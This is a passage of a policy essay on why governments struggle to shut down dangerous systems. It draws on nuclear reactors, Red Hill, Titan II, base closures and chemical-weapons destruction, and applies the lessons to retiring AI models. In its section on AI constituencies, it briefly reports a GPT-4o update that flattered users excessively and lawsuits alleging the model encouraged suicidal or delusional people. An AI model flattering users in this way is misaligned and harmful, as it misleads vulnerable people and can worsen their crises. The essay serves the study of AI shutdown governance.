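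Engineers had stopped the P reactor in April to check whether it could withstand an earthquake. They planned to take two weeks but needed four months. During that time, some of the tritium in the core decayed into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons and so makes a chain reaction harder to sustain. A DuPont engineer left out the helium-3 when calculating where the control rods should be for the restart, and made other errors.

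On 7 August the operators noticed that the P reactor was behaving very differently from the prediction. They told their supervisor, but the start-up continued, and nobody told DuPont's managers or the department. An unexplained discrepancy just over a third as large would have forced a civilian reactor to shut down. The P reactor could not hold its power, and the operators shut it down on 9 August.

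The department approved another restart that same day, after DuPont explained the problem at a meeting. Nobody had checked DuPont's analysis, and the head of the department's local safety branch said his staff lacked the expertise to do so. Six days later the department learned that the discrepancy was about twice as large as it had thought. The department had set up an outside advisory committee on nuclear safety on the National Academies' advice, but the committee's chairman first heard about the trouble from a newspaper reporter, a week after the department knew.

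A team from the department's headquarters recommended a shutdown on 15 August, and the reactor stopped two days later. Peach told Congress that the reactor had not been out of control and had put nobody in danger. It was worrying that the staff had kept running it without understanding why it was behaving as it was. The audit office had produced more than 30 reports and testimonies on the department in recent years, many describing serious safety problems in the weapons complex.

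The department itself decided to stop the N Reactor and the P reactor. No outside regulator ordered it to, but scientists, auditors, journalists and two congressional committees were watching. These cases are therefore good evidence that outside scrutiny can stop a reactor, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a regulator's legal power.

### The raid on Rocky Flats

Legal power mattered more at Rocky Flats, near Denver. The plant was the only American factory that made plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. On 6 June 1989, FBI and EPA agents searched it for evidence of environmental crimes. That November, the Department of Energy suspended plutonium work there over safety problems, including plutonium that had collected in the ventilation ducts.

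The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten offences under the hazardous-waste and clean-water laws and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors did not charge any individuals, though members of the grand jury had wanted them to. If the department had kept its exemption from the waste law, the prosecutors would have had a much weaker case. But the raid alone did not close Rocky Flats. The department had changed contractors and planned to restart the plant after fixing the problems.

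### Whether the plants were still needed

The plants may instead have closed because the United States no longer needed what they made. In February 1988 Herrington told Congress that the country was "awash in plutonium". The Soviet threat was receding, and the two sides would soon agree to deep cuts in their arsenals. On this view, safety was a convenient reason to close plants that the government would have closed anyway.

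| Site | Product | Halted | Plans after the halt | How production ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N Reactor | Plutonium | January 1987 | Repair and restart | Standby in 1988, permanent closure decided in 1991 |
| Savannah River reactors | Mainly tritium | 1988 | Restart all three in 1990 and 1991 | One ran briefly in 1992, then went on standby |
| Rocky Flats | Plutonium pits | November 1989 | Fix the problems and restart | The government ended its pit work in 1992 |

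The plutonium surplus explains the N Reactor's closure fairly well. The department stopped the reactor for safety work, then decided a year later that the plutonium did not justify restarting it. But the surplus does not explain why the department halted the tritium reactors. Tritium decays by about 5.5 percent each year, so a country that wants to keep the same number of warheads working has to make more. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1990), the contractor planned to restart one reactor in September 1990 and the others by March 1991. The department later spent more than a billion dollars on repairs, which it is unlikely to have done for reactors it wanted to close.

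Arms cuts do explain why the repaired reactors were not needed for long. The American stockpile fell from about 22,200 warheads in 1989 to about 11,000 in 1994. Half of any tritium supply decays in about 12 years, so halving the number of warheads makes the existing supply last about 12 years longer. The United States did not start making tritium again until 2003, when it used a civilian power reactor licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Similarly, pit production at Rocky Flats ended for good after President George H. W. Bush cancelled the warhead whose pits the plant was due to make.

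The evidence therefore suggests that the plants shut down because of safety concerns and stayed shut because demand fell. Without the outside reviews and the raid, the reactors and the factory would probably have run for a few more years. If the Cold War had continued, at least some of them would probably have restarted after repairs. The dates also suggest that safety was more than a pretext, because LEAF v. Hodel came in the middle of President Reagan's arms build-up and the N Reactor stopped nearly three years before the Berlin Wall fell.

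### A safety board that can only advise

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988 to examine safety at nuclear weapons plants. The board can send staff to the plants, ask for information and make recommendations to the energy secretary. But it has no regulatory authority, as Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* explains, and the Energy Department does not have to follow its recommendations. The department rejected a 2019 recommendation on the tritium plant at Savannah River, where a fire after an earthquake could expose workers to large doses of radiation. The board could then only ask for yearly progress reports, and it did not receive the one due in April 2026.

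By late 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board was short of both members and access to the facts it needs to give advice. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reported that only two of the board's five seats were filled in August 2025, and one of those two members left in October. The board needs three members for a quorum. After a year without one, it can no longer issue formal recommendations, only nonbinding advice, according to The Spokesman-Review.

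The one remaining member, Patricia Lee, wrote to Congress in July 2026. Her letter for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) describes the worst problems with access in the board's history. The department had not formally refused any request in the second half of 2025, but it refused eight in the next six months. Several of these withdrew access that the board's staff had had for years:

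- The department stopped letting the staff listen to a regular call in which its sites share safety problems. It sent the written slides instead, which left out some of the details.
- The staff lost the schedules for experiments in Nevada that use plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and could no longer attend the meetings that plan them.
- The department withheld the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules for two projects at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads.

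The board also had to abandon a review of electrical testers at Pantex, which workers rely on to protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity.

Department officials replied that some of the documents were internal or concerned decisions they had not yet made, and that others covered facilities outside the board's authority. An agency needs some room to discuss a decision before outsiders comment on it. But the board cannot tell whether a redacted passage is outside its authority, because the department decides what to black out. The board has also stopped making its inspectors' weekly reports public while it reviews them with the department for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

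In August 2026 the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four more. The department says the changes will hold contractors accountable for results instead of procedures. In November two senior Democrats, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, wrote to the department's acting inspector general to ask for an investigation (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They were concerned that the changes had ended standard reporting of accidents and injuries, and asked whether contractors had written any of the new rules.

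The department made these changes while increasing weapons production, including a renewed effort to make plutonium pits. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) describes the changes as a return to the Cold War, when the government kept outsiders away to maximise production. That comparison goes too far, because the EPA and the states still have their powers over waste. There is also no evidence that the plants have become more dangerous, but fewer people outside the department can now find out. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the dispute over access was still going on in late November.

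### Fuel above Honolulu's drinking water

The Red Hill depot supplied fuel to American ships and aircraft across the Pacific. Its 20 tanks, built inside a ridge during the Second World War, could each hold about 12.5 million gallons. They stood about 100 feet above the aquifer that supplies much of Honolulu's drinking water.

In January 2014, about 27,000 gallons of jet fuel leaked from a Navy tank in Hawaii that a contractor had recently repaired. No one became visibly ill. The following year, the EPA and Hawaii's Department of Health agreed to give the Navy about two decades to improve the tanks. In 2018, a Navy consultant estimated a 27.6 percent chance each year of a leak of 1,000 to 30,000 gallons, which implies about a 62 percent chance of at least one such leak in three years. Honolulu's water utility and environmental groups wanted the fuel moved, but the Navy maintained that the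 depot was vital and the water safe.

In May 2021 an operating error burst a pipe and spilled about 20,000 gallons of fuel. Most of it drained into a fire-suppression pipe and stayed there for six months, though the Navy believed it had recovered nearly all of the fuel. On 20 November a cart struck a valve on that pipe and the fuel escaped, some of it into a well that supplied the Navy's water system. The Navy first told the public that the spill did not threaten drinking water.

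About a week later, residents began to smell fuel in their tap water. The base commander told them there was no immediate sign of danger and that he and his staff were drinking the water. The water system served about 93,000 people, many of them in military families. Thousands reported headaches, rashes, vomiting and other symptoms, and thousands of families moved into hotels.

On 6 December Hawaii's Department of Health ordered the Navy to stop operating the depot and empty its 18 working tanks, as EPA's *Closure of the Red Hill Bulk Fuel Storage Facility* records. The Navy secretary, Carlos Del Toro, called the order a "request". Navy lawyers contested it at a state hearing and lost. In January the Navy said it would comply, but a few weeks later the federal government challenged the order in court.

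Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ended the dispute on 7 March 2022 by directing the military to empty Red Hill and close it permanently. The government dropped its lawsuits the next month. Emptying the tanks took much longer because the Navy had to repair the pipes before it could safely pump fuel through them. Tankers carried the fuel to other depots around the Pacific. By March 2024, 27 months after the state's order, the Navy had removed about 104 million gallons, according to *Navy in Cleaning Phase of Red Hill Facility* (2025). Workers began removing about 10 miles of pipe in June 2026, according to the Navy Closure Task Force-Red Hill's *Pipeline removal begins at Red Hill Bulk Fuel Storage Facility* (2026).

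### Why Red Hill closed so quickly

Hawaii could order the Navy to empty the depot, not just to manage its waste properly. Tennessee had no such power in its dispute over Y-12. In 1984, Congress had extended the hazardous-waste law to underground fuel tanks and required federal agencies to obey state rules on them. Because the tanks held ordinary fuel, the Navy could not invoke the Atomic Energy Act to keep the state out. The president could have exempted the tanks in the national interest but did not.

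Legal power was not enough on its own. Hawaii had authority over the site after the 2014 leak, but accepted an agreement that would have let the Navy use the tanks into the 2030s. The people who fell ill in 2021 made that agreement impossible to maintain. Many were the spouses and children of service members, so the Navy could not treat them as opponents of the military. Their symptoms and the smell of their water were also evidence independent of the Navy's measurements.

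Closing Red Hill was a much easier decision for Austin because the military had a substitute. He argued that a single large store had made sense in 1943, but that spreading fuel around the Pacific, on land and in tankers, would now serve the military better. LexLeader's *Navy Will Shut Red Hill Fuel Facility* attributes the decision to a new Pentagon assessment and notes that it also matched the state's order. The Pentagon could have made much the same assessment years earlier, so the substitute cannot explain why it acted in 2022. But without a substitute, the government would probably have fought the order for longer. Nobody knows whether it would have won, because Austin acted before the courts could decide.

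### A reactor that no outsider inspects

Israel's reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, has none of these outside checks. Israel built it with French help and has run it since the early 1960s. Outside experts believe it produced the plutonium for Israel's nuclear weapons, which Israel neither confirms nor denies having. Israel has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so international inspectors have no right to enter. American officials visited several times in the 1960s, but the Israelis hid the underground plant that separates plutonium.

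Most of what the public knows about Israel's nuclear site at Dimona comes from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician who gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In 2016 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that scientists had found 1,537 flaws in the reactor's ageing aluminium core. Israeli officials say the reactor is safe, and they may be right, but the government that depends on the reactor also controls the evidence. Neighbouring countries that an accident could contaminate cannot send inspectors.

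Secrecy is probably not the only reason the reactor still runs. Israel's leaders regard their nuclear deterrent as protection against the country's destruction, and they would be reluctant to give up the reactor that supplies its plutonium even if inspectors found serious faults. An inspection could still lead to repairs or a safer replacement without ending the weapons programme.

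## The organisations and constituencies that defend a system

A system's constituency and the politicians who represent it can block closure even when an outside inspector finds a serious fault. In the 1970s a few American political scientists began to study how such groups keep government programmes running, a subject they called policy termination.

Closing a dangerous system harms a few people who know they will lose, and protects many who never learn which of them would have been hurt. Suppose that closing a missile base costs 2,000 local people $30,000 each, or $60 million in total, and spares a million people downwind a risk worth $100 each, or $100 million in total. Closure is the better choice, but each loser has 300 times as much at stake as each person protected, and so has more reason to write to a senator.

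Eugene Bardach, who edited a 1976 collection of studies on policy termination, thought selfish interest was only part of the difficulty. Many people find it morally repugnant to disrupt arrangements on which others have built their livelihoods or careers, so defenders can appeal to fairness. Politicians also dislike admitting past mistakes. Bardach sorted those who push for closure into oppositionists, who think the policy is wrong; economisers, who want the money; and reformers, who want to replace the policy with something better.

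DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, gave six reasons why government organisations and policies last so long. In the version he published the following year, they are:

- Intellectual reluctance: people dislike thinking about endings, so they plan programmes as if these would last for ever.
- Institutional permanence: governments design organisations to outlive the people and problems of the moment.
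- Dynamic conservatism: an organisation under threat adapts, and finds new tasks once it has finished the old ones.
- Anti-termination coalitions: insiders join forces with suppliers, towns and legislators.
- Legal obstacles: laws and procedures restrict how quickly a government can close something.
- High start-up costs: closure takes money and political effort at the beginning, long before it saves anything.

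Later research has challenged the idea that government bodies rarely end. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve studies and concluded that most public organisations eventually disappear or lose their independence. In one study, 109 of 153 organisations ended within 23 years. Such findings depend heavily on how ending is defined, and some of the studies count a merger or even a change of name.

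A dangerous system can outlast the agency that runs it. The Atomic Energy Commission's weapons plants, for example, outlasted the commission by more than a decade. When the Air Force dissolved Strategic Air Command in 1992, other commands took over its nuclear bombers and missiles. A high rate of agency closures is therefore weak evidence that states often give up the systems those agencies run.

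### The Titan II missile

From 1963 the US Air Force kept 54 Titan II missiles in underground silos in Arizona, Kansas and Arkansas. Each carried a nine-megaton warhead, the largest the United States ever put on a long-range land-based missile, according to the Titan Missile Museum's *Titan II History*. The missile burned two liquids that ignite on contact. Crews could store both inside it indefinitely and launch it in about a minute, but a leak could poison them or cause an explosion. The Minuteman missiles that made up most of the American land-based force used solid fuel, which cannot leak.

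Three accidents in Titan II silos killed 56 people. In August 1965, a fire near Searcy, Arkansas, killed 53 workers who were upgrading a silo. It started in hydraulic fluid, and the missile's own fuel did not explode. In August 1978, a leak near Rock, Kansas, killed two airmen and forced nearby residents to evacuate. In September 1980, a technician near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket down the silo, where it pierced a fuel tank. The missile exploded more than eight hours later, killing one airman and injuring 21 others. The blast threw the warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate or leak radioactive material.

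After the Damascus explosion, the Air Force reviewed its own missile and judged it "basically safe", while acknowledging that it was potentially hazardous. The reviewers could point out that no warhead had ever gone off, but the record was worse for the people working in the silos. Excluding the 1965 fire, which had little to do with the missile's propellants, the force had suffered two fatal accidents in 17 years, both in the last 25 months.

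By then the Air Force had kept the Titan II for much longer than the ten years it originally planned, extending the missile's life with a series of upgrades, including a new guidance system. This fits deLeon's idea of dynamic conservatism, since each upgrade gave the missile wings a reason to continue. The Air Force later converted some of the retired missiles to launch satellites.

Keeping the missiles was also cheap. The museum puts the annual running cost at $1.964 million per site, or about $106 million for all 54. That is less than a fifth of what the sites and missiles had cost to build. The Titan IIs were about one in twenty of the country's long-range land-based missiles, but their large warheads carried roughly a third of that force's explosive power. A general who gave them up would save little money and would have to explain the drop in explosive power in any comparison with the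 Soviet Union.

Arms talks gave American officials another reason to delay retiring the Titan II. They considered trading it for cuts in the Soviet Union's own large missiles, though no treaty ever made that trade. The 1972 arms agreement limited each side's launchers but let the United States swap its 54 Titan IIs for the same number of missiles on submarines. A government that retires such a weapon early gets nothing in return. But this argument applies for as long as the other side might someday offer something in return, and the people near the silos carry the risk in the meantime.

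In October 1981 President Ronald Reagan announced a programme to modernise American nuclear forces, and the Air Force began retiring the Titan II to make way for newer weapons such as the MX missile. It retired the Arizona missiles first and the Arkansas ones last, in 1987. Two of the three fatal accidents had happened in Arkansas, so the Air Force does not seem to have based the order on danger.

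The decision to retire the Titan II came only 13 months after the Damascus explosion, which probably made the missile harder to defend. But the Air Force had just called it basically safe. The change in 1981 was that a new president promised the service a better missile, so in Bardach's terms the reformers won. The replacement did not have to be ready first. The first MX missiles entered service at the end of 1986, when most of the Titan IIs were already gone. Closure also did relatively little harm to the local constituencies, because all three air bases had other work and stayed open, so no town lost its main employer.

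### Nuclear weapons on alert bombers

Sandia, a government laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, developed a safer arming system in 1972. It blocks the firing circuit with two switches called strong links. One closes only when it receives a code from the operator, and the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight. A weak link in the same compartment breaks in a fire and disconnects the circuit. In 1974 G. A. Fowler, a vice president at Sandia, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission about the safety of older weapons carried by aircraft. He warned that their designers had expected them to spend most of their lives in storage, but many now sat on or near fuelled aircraft. Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reproduces the letter.

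One such weapon was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that entered service in 1972. Crews kept it loaded on bombers ready to take off within minutes. In September 1980, three days before the Titan II explosion at Damascus, an engine on a bomber carrying these missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and burned for hours. Wind blew the flames away from the weapons. The head of one of the weapons laboratories later told senators in a closed hearing that plutonium could have contaminated a large area if the wind had been different.

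The SRAM-A stayed on alert for another ten years. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, helps to explain why. An earlier review had found it "distressing" that officials identified ways to make the stockpile safer in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. The panel described several causes:

- Officials gave new weapons priority over repairs to old ones. Because they expected replacements, they left many older weapons in service that did not meet current safety standards.
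- The armed service that used a weapon always chaired the groups that reviewed its safety. Most members usually reported to that service, so a critic could put a career at risk.
- The Energy Department's senior post for nuclear weapons was vacant, or had only a temporary holder, for more than three years before October 1990.
- Safety competed with performance. Explosives that survive a fire or crash have only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as ordinary ones, so a safer warhead is heavier or less powerful. The Pentagon's rule asked for maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements", which left the user to say what those were.

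A planned replacement can prolong a danger as well as end it. Reagan's modernisation programme helped to retire the Titan II, but the prospect of a successor to the SRAM-A gave the Air Force a reason not to spend money on the existing missile. The difference may be that the Air Force could spend what it saved on the Titan II on new missiles, whereas money for safety repairs to the SRAM-A would have come out of the budget for new weapons.

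In June 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the SRAM-A off alert bombers, after the heads of the weapons laboratories had warned Congress of the danger and the press had reported it. The Cold War was ending, so the missile had lost much of its value. The order was supposed to be temporary, but in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert and cancelled the missile's planned successor.

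The House Armed Services Committee's panel praised the departments for quickly modifying nuclear artillery shells after they had discovered a serious fault. The panel also wanted to shift the burden of proof in safety disputes, so that officials would have to show that a weapon is safe rather than settle for a lack of evidence that it is dangerous.

### Why flights with nuclear bombs stopped within days

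During most of the 1960s, American bombers flew around the clock with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1966 one collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The United States reduced the flights but did not end them. On 21 January 1968 another bomber caught fire and crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland, scattering plutonium over the ice. Within days the United States stopped carrying nuclear weapons on these flights.

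The accident in Greenland was no more obviously dangerous than the one in Spain, so danger alone cannot explain how quickly the United States ended its airborne alert flights. By 1968 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 submarines carrying nuclear missiles, which a surprise attack could not destroy all at once. Only a few bombers were still flying alert missions each day. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had already wanted to stop the flights to save money, but the Joint Chiefs opposed this. Greenland also belonged to Denmark, an ally whose public policy was to allow no nuclear weapons on its territory, so the crash embarrassed both governments.

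Ending the flights also threatened hardly anyone's job. The bombers, crews and bases remained, and the aircraft went back to waiting on the runway. The change needed only an order, with no new law, factory or budget. The same was true of taking the SRAM-A off alert, so the difficulty of acting doesn't fully explain why one took days and the other 16 years. The crash at Thule had already happened, and a foreign government knew about it. The danger from the SRAM-A was described mostly in secret reports, so the Air Force could privately weigh it against a mission it still valued.

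Stopping the flights had a fairly clear benefit. The House committee's panel found that no American nuclear weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident between the end of the flights and its 1990 report, after two such accidents in the previous two years. Luck played some part, as the fire at Grand Forks shows. The United States still kept nuclear-armed bombers ready on the ground, so it removed the most dangerous part of the practice without giving up the weapons.

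### Base closures and the vote on a whole list

DeLeon proposed giving agencies good reasons to examine their programmes and end the deficient ones themselves. Hill, Glennan and Bodilly (1986), in *Obstacles to the Termination of Air Force Activities*, made a similar suggestion when a new budget law threatened to force cuts. They wrote that the Air Force might prefer to choose its own terminations because that could be the best way to keep control of its missions and character. This approach could work for a programme that an agency regards as a burden, but it is less likely to work for a system at the centre of the agency's mission, like the bomber force.

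The United States tried a different remedy for surplus military bases. A 1977 law had required studies and advance notice to Congress before the Pentagon could close a large base, which gave local defenders time to organise. The Pentagon closed hardly any major bases in the following decade. In May 1988 Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci set up an independent commission to list bases for closure, and in October Congress passed a law that gave its recommendations legal force. The defence secretary had to accept or reject the whole list, and Congress could then stop the closures only by passing a resolution against all of them.

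Under a revised procedure that Congress adopted in 1990, the Pentagon uses published criteria to propose a list of military bases to close. A commission holds hearings and can change the list. The president and then Congress must accept or reject the whole list. If Congress does nothing within a set period, the closures go ahead.

Suppose that closing one military base saves US taxpayers $43.5 million a year, or $100,000 for each of the 435 House districts, but costs the district that contains it $20 million. That district's representative will fight hard to save the base, and the others have so little at stake that they will readily trade their votes for a favour. If the House must instead vote on a fixed list of 30 such bases, each in a different district, closing them all saves $3 million per district, and 405 districts get that saving without losing a base. Representatives cannot trade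 votes to save one base because they cannot remove it from the list. The 30 whose districts lose a base can still vote against the whole list and tell their voters that they tried.

The commissions of 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005 approved the closure of about 120 major bases, along with many smaller sites. This is strong evidence that the right procedure can overcome a local constituency. The process has known limits, however:

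- Congress has to authorise each round, and it refused the Pentagon's repeated requests for another in the 2010s. Legislators can still protect bases by never allowing a list.
- Politics did not disappear. In 1995 President Bill Clinton accepted the list but arranged for private firms to take over maintenance work at two large bases in California and Texas, which preserved many jobs. Critics in Congress saw this as a way round the commission.
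- Closing bases costs money at first. The Pentagon expected the 2005 round to cost about $21 billion, but it cost about $35 billion. The political scientist Janet Frantz had observed in 1997 that people often promote terminations as a way to save money even though the short-term costs are considerable.
- The commissions looked for bases that the military could do without. Their criteria gave priority to military value, so a dangerous base that the Pentagon valued highly would have stayed open.

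The method also depends on having many similar things to close, so a government with one dangerous reactor or one essential AI system could not group it with others on a list. It could still copy other parts of the process, such as an independent recommendation and a rule that closure goes ahead unless legislators vote to stop it.

DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, named three reasons for ending programmes: saving money, inefficiency and political ideology, of which ideology seemed the most important. Danger is not among them, and in the cases above it was usually not enough to end a programme unless one of these reasons also applied or the owner wanted a newer weapon more.

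Compensation can also weaken a constituency. When a base closed, the government gave the community planning grants and often the land itself. Turnheim, who studies how societies phase out technologies, counts retraining and regional aid among the measures that reduce opposition and prepare people for a closure. He warns that such help can fail or backfire if it comes without conditions, as when a government bails out a firm and asks for little in return, or retrains workers where there are no jobs.

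### Who would defend an AI system

The constituency for AI includes the companies that develop models, the contractors that build them into other products, the investors who pay for data centres, the government agencies that use the models and the general public. Barnett argues that as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI, the most visible harms of holding it back will grow, even if the risks of continuing are larger. Investors have already paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. Barnett also thinks the leaders of AI companies are likely to be the people who most believe in the technology's benefits. A government can also join the constituency by backing a developer, as in an exercise run by the research institute RAND, or through its own staff, such as the military users who resisted losing Claude.

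The companies have begun to spend heavily on politics. OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying the US government in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety law. Meta has also set up political funds. According to Barnett, an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site meant to discredit critics.

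This spending shows that the industry can organise, but most of it concerns regulation, not the shutdown of a particular system. The industry is also divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. When a government drops one company's model, that company's competitors gain customers, as they did when the Pentagon replaced Claude. An AI company therefore has much less reason to defend a rival's model than to oppose a limit on all advanced models. A town with a military base, by contrast, seldom gains when another town loses one.

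Users can defend a model without money or organisation. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some said losing it felt like losing a friend. They protested online, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying users.

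In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. Families later sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged relatives who were suicidal or delusional. OpenAI has denied responsibility. The protest therefore prolonged the use of a model that some people believed was harmful, though OpenAI had not removed it as a safety measure.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after its first attempt. Users protested again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. It had announced the date two weeks in advance and said that newer models let people choose a warmer style. It also said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, although that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

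Bardach distinguished policies that end in an explosion, through a single decision, from those that end in a long whimper, as they gradually lose support. OpenAI failed when it tried to remove GPT-4o suddenly, but succeeded after most users had moved to something else. The United States ended its airborne alert in a similar way, reducing the flights before stopping them. Waiting for users to move is sensible when a company only wants to save computing power, but a developer that found a serious danger in a popular model might not have six months to wait.

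## Shutdowns that take decades, and shutdowns that are reversed

OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back within about a day in August 2025 because it still had the model. If a defence ministry changes its mind about giving up a weapon, contractors may already have demolished the factory, and the people who knew the work may have retired. A decision to close a system is only an order, which a later government can cancel, and much of the danger remains until someone destroys the system.

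Some obstacles to a restart are physical: the material is gone, workers have dismantled the plant, or nobody with the right skills is left. Others are legal, such as a law against the system or a treaty that is hard to leave. Both kinds slow a restart. Suppose that in any given year there is a 10 percent chance that the government wants the system back. Over 20 years, the chance that it wants the system back at least once is 88 percent. If a restart takes a day, the chance of a restart is also 88 percent. If it takes three years of uninterrupted work, and the work stops whenever the government loses interest, the chance drops to about 1.6 percent. The example exaggerates the effect, because a government that wants a weapon usually goes on wanting it for several years.

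### Destroying the American chemical stockpile

The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 but kept more than 31,000 tons of nerve agents and blister agents, which burn the skin and lungs. In November 1985 Congress ordered the Defense Department to destroy the stockpile by 30 September 1994.

Congress originally planned to replace the country's chemical weapons with new ones. The U.S. Code (1994), which prints the law with its amendments, shows that Congress tied the destruction of the old weapons to the purchase of binary weapons, which keep two less toxic chemicals apart until the shell or bomb is on its way to the target. If the new weapons were late, the Defense Department could keep up to a tenth of the old ones past the deadline. The United States resumed making chemical weapons in December 1987, after 18 years, and stopped in 1990 as it and the Soviet Union agreed to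 cut their stocks. In 1992 Congress removed the link to binary weapons, so the old stockpile was to be destroyed without being replaced.

The work took until July 2023. Early projections put the cost at about $1.4 billion, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2023). The later estimates in this table come from GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1991) and *Chemical Weapons* (2003).

| Date | Cost | Expected end of destruction |
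|---|---|---|
| Early projections | $1.4 billion | 1994 |
| 1991 | $6.5 billion | 1999 |
| 1998 | $15 billion | 2005, leaving out two sites with no agreed method |
| 2001 | $24 billion | 2011, leaving out the same two sites |
| Outcome | About $42 billion | July 2023 |

The final figure allows for inflation, unlike the first. In recent prices the first estimate would be about $4 billion, so the real cost grew roughly tenfold, not thirtyfold.

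Part of the delay came from the weapons themselves, which were not designed to be taken apart. Some held explosives and rocket fuel as well as nerve agent. The Army's original method was to dismantle each weapon by machine and burn the pieces in separate furnaces. The first plant started in 1990 on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. Work there and at Tooele in Utah, which held 44 percent of the stockpile, went more slowly than the Army's engineers had expected. Crews needed more time than planned to refit a plant for each new type of weapon, and environmental regulators limited how fast they could burn the agent.

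Management was also poor. GAO found that responsibility for overseeing the programme had moved between the Army and the Pentagon three times. The post of programme manager was empty for nearly a year from April 2002, and the person who then took it resigned after four months.

People living near the sites objected to incineration because they feared poison would escape through the chimneys. GAO (2000) expected the Army to destroy about 90 percent of the stockpile by 2007, but not the remaining 10 percent, stored at Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky, because those two states would not accept burning. In 1997 Congress had suspended planning for incinerators there and told the Pentagon to study other methods. Both sites eventually used neutralisation, which breaks down the agent with water and other chemicals. The Army had destroyed nearly 90 percent of the stockpile by January 2012,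 and the two remaining sites took another eleven years.

Local opposition in this case delayed a shutdown that the opponents wanted. Craig Williams, who led the citizens' commission in Kentucky, told Rozei (2023), in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, that the main challenge was getting the military to drop a method it had chosen without asking the public. Residents may have been right to want a safer method, but GAO warned in 2003 that delays kept the public exposed to the stored weapons. A fair comparison would have set the risk of burning the weapons soon against the risk of storing them for ten more years and then neutralising them.

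### What kept the destruction going

Congress postponed its own deadline in 1988, 1991 and 1992, eventually to the end of 2004. A programme this late and expensive might have lost its funding, but it had some legal protection that repairs to the SRAM-A missile did not. The law put its money in a separate account, outside the budgets of the armed services, so the services could not spend it on something else.

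Under the same law, if the United States ratified a treaty banning chemical weapons, the treaty's deadline would replace the one set by Congress. In 1997 the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gave members until April 2007 to destroy their stocks, with interim targets of 1 percent after three years, 20 percent after five and 45 percent after seven. The United States met the first two targets early. The convention allowed an extension of up to five years, but the United States missed the extended deadline too. The other members then let it continue destroying its stocks, with regular progress reports, on a schedule that ended on 30 September 2023.

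Nobody punished the United States for being late, but Rozei reports that American officials worried that Iran, Syria and Russia would call the delays hypocritical. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, monitored the destruction. OPCW (2023) confirmed that the Blue Grass plant destroyed the last declared American weapon on 7 July.

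The United States would probably have destroyed most of the stockpile without the convention, since the work began seven years before ratification and the ageing weapons had little military use. The convention probably mattered most for the final 10 percent. By 2012 a government short of money could have left those weapons in their bunkers indefinitely, but only by openly breaking a treaty it wanted others to obey.

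The inspectors could verify only what countries had declared. Russia declared about 40,000 tons, the largest stockpile in the world, and destroyed it, but the OPCW and many governments have accused it of keeping secret stocks. After the United States destroyed its last weapon, it still had to dispose of the waste from the process and decommission the destruction plants, according to the Department of Defense. The head of the citizens' commission at Pueblo told Rozei that the closure of the plant and the loss of its jobs was the biggest issue facing the community.

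### Five countries leave the landmine treaty

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes these as the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

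A member can leave by giving notice and explaining its reasons. The main condition, quoted in the United Nations (2025) notice of Estonia's withdrawal, is that a withdrawal takes effect after six months. If the country is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

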